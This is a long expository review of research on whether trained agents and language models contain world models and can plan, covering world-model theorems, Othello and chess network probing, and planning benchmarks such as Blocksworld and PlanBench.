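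Two decades before Brooks's paper, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady against disturbances, such as an airport's control tower. They rated a regulator as better the lower the entropy of its outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. If a regulator gave two responses to the same event and they led to different outcomes, favouring one response would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator couldn't have been among the best. If both responses led to the same outcome, dropping one would make the regulator simpler.

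Conant and Ashby called this fixed mapping from events to responses a model of the system. Richens and colleagues object that the mapping could be constant. Suppose a closed blind keeps a darkroom dark in any weather. A device that always closes the blind is a perfect regulator, so by this theorem it is a model of the weather, although it holds no information about it. Conant and Ashby themselves admitted that "model" has so many possible definitions that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definition.

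### What the newer theorem assumes

The 2025 theorem is about predicting what happens next, which a constant response can't do. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other. It also assumes that the agent can always see the current state.

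The agent receives a goal and the history so far and returns one action, always the same one for the same inputs. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *goal depth* n is the number of simple goals in the longest sequence, so "reach C, then D, then F" has depth 3.

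The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

For every goal up to depth n, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 75% as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about the agent's internal workings or training.

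### Inferring a probability from choices

Suppose drivers in the six-junction town sometimes miss the turning at A, so that "east" leads to B with probability 0.7 and otherwise to D. An outsider can infer this probability by giving the agent a goal with two options. The car starts at D. In the first option, it must drive north, then try to go east from A ten times and reach B on at most k of those attempts. In the second, it must drive east, then make the same ten attempts and reach B on more than k.

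The agent has to return to A between attempts, but there is no time limit on the return. It can reach A from anywhere, so its first move doesn't change the odds of the later attempts and only shows which alternative it has chosen.

When k is 6, the first alternative has a 35% chance of success and the second 65%, so the best possible agent drives east. When k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, and it drives north. The outsider raises k from zero, notes that the choice changes at 7 out of 10, and estimates the probability as 0.7. A worse agent may switch at the wrong point, but with δ = 0.5 it can choose the less likely alternative only if that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8. Repeating this for every combination of junction, move and result gives an estimate of the whole transition function.

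Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is never further from the true probability P than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two simple goals (going east from A, then arriving at B or elsewhere) and the first move adds one, so 50 attempts give a depth of 101.

| P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
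| 0.5 | 101 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one still reveals an accurate probability if its goals are deep enough. But for P = 0.01, the possible error is larger than the probability, even for a perfect agent, so agents can do well without knowing much about unlikely results.

Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free shortcut leads to general agents, and that training one is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. They also think the result could be useful for safety, because people could extract a model from a capable agent whose environment they don't understand. They leave methods that would work at a larger scale to future work.

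#### Immediate goals

The argument depends on goals that take several steps. An agent that wants to be at B one step after leaving A only needs to know that east is its best move, and it would make the same choice whether east worked 60% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices can't be used to bound the transition probabilities, even if every choice is the best possible.

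#### The experiment

The researchers tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For the most-trained agents, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For the least-trained agents, it never fell below 0.155. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition on δ, but the method still worked when average performance was good.

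However, each of these agents had explicitly learned a model and used it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent designed without a model acquires one.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. For agents that do, he needs δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. With m attempts, the maximum error is

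√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L / 3m + 1 / m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, this comes to 0.11 when δ = 0, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem.

The other assumption was that the agent can see which state it is in. Cifuentes proved that the result holds without this assumption, even if every junction looks the same and the agent may never know where it is. This is possible because the test goals have no time limit. After its first move, the car can drive at random and will eventually have gone east from A ten times. Only the first choice requires any knowledge, and the agent may achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

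Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It does fail in some environments if the goals describe what the agent observes instead of the true state. For example, if every junction looks alike, an agent can achieve all such goals without knowing anything about the streets.

He also found simpler test goals with only two sequences to choose from, such as succeeding r times in a row or failing s times in a row. For agents that don't choose at random, these goals make the error shrink faster as they get deeper.

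### What the agent itself has

The largest gap in the argument is that the agent may not represent or use the information an outsider can extract from it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this, claiming that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. In the example, the agent only has to decide which of two alternatives is more likely. The outsider gets the figure of 0.7 by comparing the agent's answers to several questions, and that figure need not be in the agent's activations while it answers any one of them.

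An artificial example shows how wide the gap can be. A program could store one number for each combination of junction, move and result, the value of k at which the first move should change, and drive at random after that move. By Cifuentes's argument, this program does as well as possible on all the either-or goals. An outsider could recover the entire transition function from it, but the program couldn't drive directly from A to F.

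The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, so this program is not a counterexample. But the proof uses only a small set of goals, about n for each probability, and applies equally to the program. Richens and colleagues regard the small set as a strength, because an agent that learns a few simple tasks must then know enough to generalise, in principle, to any task. In practice, the agent still needs a procedure to turn the stored numbers into predictions and search through them.

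A really general agent probably does more than this program. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that nobody could store an answer to each, and calculating answers from a model is an obvious alternative. It is reasonable to guess that an efficient agent would work this way, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Intervening on the agent's activations could give more direct evidence that it uses a model.

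The method does have an advantage over probes because the same extraction procedure works for every agent that meets the conditions, whereas researchers have to fit a probe to each network. It also recovers what actions do, not just the current state.

The theorem contradicts Brooks less than it seems to. Its agents must commit with their first move, before they can test the turning at A. Observing the world doesn't help at that point, so they need to know the odds in advance. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals face such choices when a failed attempt could kill them. A robot that can experiment safely doesn't need this knowledge at the start, although it will have acquired some by the time it satisfies the theorem's conditions. Even then, the knowledge could be spread across many independent processes, with no central model of the kind Brooks opposed.

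### Uneven and narrow competence

The original theorem assumes one failure rate for all goals, but real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers only agents that choose each move from the goal and the current state, without remembering their progress. It proves that if such an agent is imperfect, then for any level short of 100%, its failure rate will reach that level at some depth. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it means that an outsider can't count on making up for an agent's poor performance by asking about ever deeper goals.

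Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If the agent's choices about that transition pass a test, its estimated probability is close to the true one. In one comparison using goals of depth 100, their guarantee limits the error to 0.0067, while the original bound gives 0.053. The test requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a known environment but not for learning about an unknown one. They also show that where an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model under which the same behaviour looks competent.

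They tried this in a simulated maze of 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, the agent found near-optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, it often got stuck in loops. These agents also planned with an explicit model.

At the other extreme is an agent with a single purpose. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate what its policy reveals in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They consider an agent that has one fixed action for each state and earns the most reward possible. An outsider who starts with no knowledge of the transition probabilities, and learns which policy is best, gains exactly

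(number of states) × log₂(number of actions) bits

With six junctions and four possible moves at each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible policies. Swapping the effects of actions turns any environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the best policy therefore rules out all but 1/4,096 of them, which amounts to 6 × 2 = 12 bits of information about the environment.

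Twelve bits is just enough to write down one move for each junction. A table of each move's results would take about 62 bits even if every move had only one possible result, and exact probabilities would take far more. Every optimal policy therefore carries some information about its environment, but an agent with one purpose can manage with very little. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form that information takes.

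### Coping with a changed world

All these results assume that the environment stays the same. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a theorem about agents that adapt when the environment changes. If an agent makes nearly optimal decisions after each of a large set of changes to the process that generates its data, then in almost all environments an outsider can use those decisions to work out an approximate causal model. This model specifies what causes what and how strongly, and it is exact if the decisions are optimal.

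Suppose a program forecasts traffic jams from the sound of car horns. Jams cause hooting, but records of the two would fit equally well with hooting causing jams. If the council then bans hooting, silence no longer means that the road is clear. A program that treats jams as the cause of hooting will predict jams at their usual rate, while one that treats hooting as the cause will predict fewer. To forecast correctly after the ban, the program must therefore represent the causal direction correctly.

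Richens and Everitt tested the idea on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden variables, and examined how errors in the recovered model depended on the quality of the decisions. Their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts, which excludes driving because each move changes the state.

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The transition function doesn't always show which of two simultaneous events caused the other, and an agent can achieve any goal in an unchanging world without knowing this. Their theorem also doesn't cover the closure of the street between C and F. An agent could meet all the theorem's conditions before the closure, have an accurate model of every street, and still drive into the barrier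 afterwards.

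## How different tests judge the same Othello network

Researchers have applied more of these tests to networks trained on the board game Othello than to any other case, and the results seem to contradict one another. Some studies found a model of the board inside the network, others found a large collection of local rules, and in one test a trained network did worse than an untrained one. The results differ partly because researchers define "world model" differently and partly because they did not all examine the same network.

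Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The state of the game is what occupies each square and whose turn it is.

### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict the next move. Its training data listed only the squares played, such as "F4", and did not include the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves and the other on about 112,000 championship games.

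On new games, the top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the network trained on championship games and 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers trained another network without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

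The next test was whether a probe could read the board from the network's activations. Whether a square is occupied is easy to tell from the list of moves, because a disc never leaves the board. Its colour is harder, since the disc may have flipped several times. A linear probe for black, white or empty was wrong on more than 20% of squares. A probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong on as few as 1.7% for the network trained on synthetic games and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. The same kind of probe was wrong on over 25% for a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't working out the colours by itself.

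An intervention showed that the network uses this information. The researchers edited the activations to change one disc on the board they encode, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit cut the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, a result that a list of remembered positions couldn't produce.

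### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same synthetic network and found that the earlier linear probe had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Its poor result had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Their own linear probe classified about 75% of squares correctly when the labels were black, white and empty, and up to 99.6% when they were mine, theirs and empty, where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move.

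Labelling each disc black or white gives the same information as labelling it "mine" or "theirs", once one knows whose turn it is. But "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can convert one set of labels into the other. "Mine" and "theirs" are also more useful for a network that predicts legal moves, because the rule about trapping discs is the same for both players.

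The new labels, "mine" and "theirs", also made it simpler to edit the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "theirs" to "mine" by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

Under a definition that allows only linear probes, the same network has a world model if the examiner describes discs by owner but not by colour. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. In their example from physics, a unit that encodes the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents the squared distance used in Newton's law of gravitation.

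The way probes describe the board can still be improved. Ordinary probes learn a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and label, although the square and the owner of the disc on it are different concepts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses probes that represent the two separately.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features.

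### A board built from local rules

None of this explains how the network works out the state of the board. A person would update it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't, because it would need a layer for every move, and OthelloGPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

Later work found many separate rules instead, each covering a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that researchers had traced to a single neuron. If A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. This is correct when the move at A4 has trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But the rule doesn't take into account who owned those discs before the move, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have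 to correct it.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict the neuron's activity. In the layer they numbered 5, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Many of these neurons respond to a pattern, such as a certain diagonal, that makes one particular move legal.

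They also switched off the neurons for one pattern and measured the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, this probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability up.

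### The same networks judged by their moves

Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 compression and distinction tests on both original networks. The synthetic network scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When two openings led to the same board, the championship network almost always failed to treat them alike.

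They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, as in the taxi experiment. At least 96% of the synthetic network's games were still valid, even with half its moves replaced. The championship network's games were all valid when it chose every move, but only 66% were valid with 1% of moves replaced, and 5% with 10% replaced. At 1%, more than half of all 60-move games would contain no replacement, so most of the games that did contain one must have been invalid.

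The older tests did show some of this difference between the networks, although Vafa and colleagues say they didn't. In the 2022 study, the championship network made illegal choices about 500 times as often as the other network, and its probe was wrong on about six squares per board. The probes and the behavioural tests identify the same network as having the better model, though the gap looks far wider in the behavioural tests.

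The championship network's scores may also somewhat understate how well it tracks the board. Experts seldom play legal but terrible moves, so a network that imitates them will give those moves a low probability, and the test then counts them as rejected. This could lower distinction recall even if the network tracked the board perfectly, but it doesn't explain the illegal moves after a replacement.

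The synthetic network also has flaws. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability it gives to all illegal moves. The total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which counts only the network's top choice. Cao and colleagues could also use linear probes to tell legal from illegal moves, and one type of violation from another, but they left it to future work to test whether the network uses that information.

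### The board as a basis for new tasks

The inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes a network on a few examples with a random label for each board, gives the least favorable result. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues applied it to their own 12-layer transformer, trained on 20 million games. It scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. The same kind of network, fine-tuned from random weights with no prior Othello training, scored 0.708 and 0.843.

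As on the line of five positions, the pretrained network tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves. It scored 0.458 at distinguishing such pairs and 0.625 at distinguishing other pairs. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board. Networks of a newer design called Mamba often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. The researchers conclude that the networks recover "enough of" the board to calculate legal next moves.

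This is a reasonable account of what training on next moves encourages, but the comparison with the untrained network is weak evidence that the trained network doesn't represent the board. All the test inputs came from 210 ten-move openings that were reorderings of one another, so many of the boards were similar. A network that stored every square perfectly but tended to give similar boards similar labels would score badly at distinguishing boards, because the labels in this test are random. That tendency would help with most real questions about a board.

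The results on less artificial tasks fit this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. For whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Training on Othello moves evidently helped the transformer judge features of the board, but did not lead it to treat each board as a separate case.

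### Which verdicts conflict

| Test | Network | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear probe and edits (Li and colleagues, 2022) | Synthetic | A readable board that changes the moves when edited | Passes |
| Linear probe and edits (Nanda and colleagues) | Synthetic | The same, with a simpler reading | Passes for mine/theirs; the probe fails for black/white |
| Rule search (Singh and colleagues) | Synthetic | Neurons that follow short rules | Nearly half in one layer do |
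| Compression and distinction (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Synthetic | Moves that depend on the board, not on the route to it | Passes |
| Compression and distinction (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) | Championship | The same | Fails |
| Inductive bias probe (Vafa and colleagues, 2025) | A separate 12-layer network | New tasks learned board by board | Weak |

The two conclusions from 2024 don't conflict, because they are about different networks. The network trained on synthetic games had about 180 times as many games to learn from as the one trained on expert games, so the two conclusions also don't show that expert games are bad training data for world models.

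Balogh and Jelasity compared two chess networks, one trained on 500,000 random games and the other on 500,000 expert games. Against an opponent playing random legal moves, the network trained on random games eventually made an illegal move in 95% of games, and the one trained on expert games did so in 82%. Chess may differ from Othello, but the result suggests that the amount of data could explain much of the championship network's failure.

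The 2025 result doesn't contradict the probes either. A network can store a board and use it to choose moves without using it the same way when it learns something new. Also, with 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent.

The dispute over heuristics is mostly about what "world model" means. Li and colleagues, in their later paper on definitions, require that a simple function can read the board from the network's activations but not from its input or output. They set no condition on how the network computes the board, so a board computed from hundreds of partial rules can qualify. Others, who see those rules as evidence against a coherent world model, use the term for something more compact, such as one procedure for flipping discs that works anywhere on the board.

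### How a board and heuristics can coexist

OthelloGPT seems to work out the board first and then apply rules about which moves are legal. Singh and colleagues attribute the first step to the earlier layers and the second to the next two. Their decision trees predicted neuron activity about equally well from the true board and from the board that probes decoded from the activations, as one would expect if the rules take the internal board as their input.

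Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its full board becomes correct. Few empty squares remain by then, and most are legal moves, so a simpler check may be enough, such as whether a square is surrounded. Yet editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed its moves as expected, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network apparently uses both the board and the shortcut in the same positions, and Li and colleagues accept in a later paper that its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

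The existing experiments don't show whether the network has a general rule for flipping discs. Editing its internal board state can't settle this, because a set of local rules that reads the altered board would also give the right moves. Removing games that open with C5 from the training data can't either, since the same lines of discs appear in games with other openings. A better test would remove every game in which one particular line flips, such as B4 and C4 between A4 and D4, and then check whether the network flips that line correctly. It would if it had learned a general rule from the other lines, but not if it had learned only local rules.

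*MetaOthello* (2026) trains networks on one variant of the game or on several at once, and these networks could be used for a related test. If a network uses the same internal board for several sets of rules, a single edit to that board should change its moves correctly under each set.

The closest thing to a factual disagreement is in research on chess. Balogh and Jelasity report that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads has no causal role. One of their attacks plays the legal move that makes the probe's board least accurate. If the network depended on that board, the attack should provoke many illegal moves. Against the network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 67% for randomly chosen moves.

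The chess probes, however, read the last layer, but the most effective edits in the 2022 Othello study began in the middle of the network. In Othello the board is harder to read at the last layer, where the nonlinear probe's error rises from 1.7% to 4.6%. The chess networks might use a representation of the board in earlier layers but not in the last one. Making similar edits to their middle layers, changing pieces instead of discs, would show whether the networks for the two games really differ.

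Another chess study, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), looks more favourable, reporting almost perfect legal-move accuracy even on positions unlike those in training. That figure is an average over a set of test positions, while Balogh and Jelasity searched for positions where a network fails, so both results can be correct.

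## Planning as finding a valid sequence of actions

The chess networks nearly always made legal moves, but planning also requires that the moves lead to a goal. Automated planning, the field that grew out of programs like STRIPS, defines both requirements exactly. Its definition concerns only the plan a system produces, so researchers can apply it to a language model without examining the model's activations.

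A planning task has five parts:

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ is partial, meaning it gives no next state for an action that is impossible in the current state. These cases are the cells with a dash in the table for the six-junction town. A plan a₁, …, a_T is *executable* if γ gives a next state, s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t), at every step. An executable plan is *valid* if its last state, s_T, is in G.

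For a trip from A to F, "east, east, south" is valid. "East, east" is executable but ends at C, and "east, south" is not executable because no street leads south from B.

### Checking a plan for three blocks

The standard test is Blocksworld, in which one hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. It can put the block on the table or on another block with nothing on top.

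Suppose the red block is on the blue one, and the blue and yellow blocks are on the table. The goal is to have blue on yellow and yellow on red. A checker goes through a proposed plan one action at a time:

| Step | Action | What must be true | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift red off blue | Red is on blue with nothing on top; hand empty | Hand holds red; blue is clear |
| 2 | Put red on the table | Hand holds red | Red is on the table; hand empty |
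| 3 | Pick up yellow | Yellow is on the table with nothing on top; hand empty | Hand holds yellow |
| 4 | Put yellow on red | Hand holds yellow; nothing on red | Yellow is on red; hand empty |
| 5 | Pick up blue | Blue is on the table with nothing on top; hand empty | Hand holds blue |
| 6 | Put blue on yellow | Hand holds blue; nothing on yellow | Blue is on yellow; hand empty |

Every action is possible and both goals are true at the end, so the checker accepts the plan.

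Another plan takes the goals in the order given. It also starts by moving red to the table, then puts blue on yellow, which achieves the first goal after four steps. Its fifth step is to pick up yellow, and the checker rejects the plan there because blue is on top of yellow. If the plan stopped after step 4, every action would be possible, but the checker would still reject it because yellow is not on red.

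The checker does not test how a plan was found. A stored list of answers would pass, and so would a simple recipe that solves any solvable Blocksworld task by putting every block on the table and then building the towers from the bottom up. The dispute about language models is partly about whether a system that follows such a recipe is planning.

### The case that language models retrieve plans

The best-known sceptic is Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that language models cannot plan by themselves. They think a model does "approximate retrieval", producing something that resembles the plans in its training data, and that people mistake this for planning because they seldom carry out the results. For example, a wedding plan can read well even if one step makes a later one impossible.

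One argument is that a language model takes the same time to produce each word however hard the question is, so it can't be reasoning its way to an answer. This argument is weaker for newer models that write out long reasoning before answering, since they can write more for a harder task. Another argument is that models can't check their own work. On a graph-colouring puzzle, GPT-4 was no better at recognising correct solutions than at finding them. When it criticised its own answers, it rejected correct ones and did worse than it did without the criticism.

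Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a system called LLM-Modulo. The language model generates a plan, an external checker tests it, and any errors it finds are included in the next prompt. A plan that passes is valid if the checker has the right rules, but the model may never generate one. In Blocksworld, the system solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the blocks and actions, it solved only about 10%, because the model rarely generated anything close to a solution.

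### PlanBench and the disguised tasks

Much of the early evidence came from *PlanBench*, a benchmark the same group introduced (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022). It has eight kinds of test, including finding a plan, finding an optimal plan and replanning after an unexpected change. GPT-4 found a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld tasks. Given a sequence of executable actions, it predicted the resulting state correctly in 31.8% of cases, so it was also a poor predictive model of the blocks.

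PlanBench also replaces the names with misleading words or random strings. In one disguised version, the actions include "attack" and "feast", and the goal may be to make one object "crave" another. The task is otherwise identical, and a conventional planning program does equally well on this version and the original because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that no ordinary language model reached 5% on the version with misleading words. On the plain version, the best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 62.6%. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems. This is strong evidence that those models depended on familiar wording.

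OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the plain tasks, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. On larger tasks that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with plain names. It recognised only 27% of impossible tasks as impossible and gave a full plan for 54%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) then added an external checker, which raised the score on the larger tasks to 98.2% within seven rounds.

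### Results with newer models

These scores are out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of which were disguised.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder tasks. They generated 360 new ones in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models had no tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

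| System | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have reused what it had learned about them. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain why it still did so well. It solved more Blocksworld tasks than Scorpion Maidu (34 to 29) but fewer tasks about planetary rovers (16 to 31). It also needed far more computing power than a planner running on one processor core.

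Newer models can plan further without tools, but their plans are often longer than necessary. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models for the shortest solution to puzzles in which numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 board. All 1,200 plans from each of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were valid, including those for puzzles that need 50 or 60 moves. On puzzles that need up to 40 moves, only 27%, 24% and 10% of their plans, respectively, were the shortest possible. Weaker models often failed outright. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 56% of the same puzzles.

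Cheng and Ling chose puzzles with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place. Many sliding puzzles also require moving tiles away from their places, so the perfect scores may not carry over to those puzzles.

### Plain-language tasks with a hidden checker

Real users describe tasks in ordinary language, and developers often add methods that are supposed to improve a model's planning. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether those methods work. Each system read a plain-language description of a task, and its actions were checked against a formal model that it never saw.

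In one task, two servers each handle one batch of web traffic, and a third batch is waiting. The goal is to have the first server handle all three batches and to switch off the second. A valid plan removes the second server's batch, assigns it and the waiting batch to the first server, then switches off the second. If a system tries to switch off the second server at the start, the checker rejects the action because the server is still handling traffic.

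The benchmark has 50 tasks in five domains: Blocksworld, a robot with two grippers, parcel delivery, server management and hospital beds. Ten of the tasks are impossible. The researchers tested four models. In the *offline* tests, the model returned a complete plan or declared the task impossible, using one of six prompting methods. In the *online* tests, it worked as an agent, using one of three designs, and could inspect the situation between actions. A single impossible action ended the attempt. The models made 1,800 attempts in all.

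Success on the 40 solvable tasks was as follows:

| Model | Offline, direct request | Offline, best method | Online, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |

GPT-4o did best when the prompt told it to reason step by step. None of the gains from prompting was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but with only 40 tasks, a gain had to be at least 25 percentage points to reach significance. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model generate and score several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models.

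The researchers also measured whether every action was possible, how each plan's length compared with that of the shortest possible plan, how often agents looked before acting, and whether systems recognised impossible tasks. Offline, 89% of failed plans contained an impossible action. Of the valid plans, 83% were as short as possible.

The drop in the online tests is odd, because an agent could have looked up the whole task, made a complete plan and then carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent that did this would score at least as well as the same model offline. Instead, agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a critic, a second call to the same model to review each action, didn't help, which fits Kambhampati's doubts about self-checking.

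Systems recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and 13 of those were on a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts.

The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for such models. All four models are old, so the percentages don't show how well current models plan. Success varied more between models than between methods, which suggests that a newer model would help more than a cleverer prompt. It is unclear whether newer models are better at recognising impossible tasks, because the planning-competition and sliding-puzzle tests scored only valid plans.

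### What should count as being able to plan

Researchers who accept all these numbers can still disagree about whether language models plan. Some, like Kambhampati, require a reliable procedure that works on any task of the same form, whatever its length or wording. For others, a high rate of valid plans, sensible written reasoning, or success by a model working with a planner is enough. Human performance by each standard would be a useful comparison.

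*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) provides a little evidence on human planners. Researchers gave 50 people one Blocksworld task each, with a bonus for a valid plan. Thirty-nine succeeded, 35 of them with the shortest possible plan. The paper's later version adds that all 11 failed plans contained an impossible action, which was also the most common mistake in the language models' failed plans. In a second group, 10 of 49 people failed. The tasks were short and used ordinary names. People would very likely do worse on long or disguised tasks, though the study didn't test that.

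#### A reliable procedure

The strict standard implies that people can't plan, since about a fifth of them failed an easy task. A defender of the standard could reply that people know a procedure that always works, such as putting every block on the table first, and sometimes make mistakes when using it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning often follows the same procedure, so its failures could be excused in the same way.

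Slips would also explain some of the failures on long tasks. A planner that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a 40-step plan 67% of the time and a 200-step plan 13% of the time. Lower scores on longer plans are therefore weak evidence of retrieval. It is better evidence if scores fall when only the names change, although nonsense names might make a person slip more often too.

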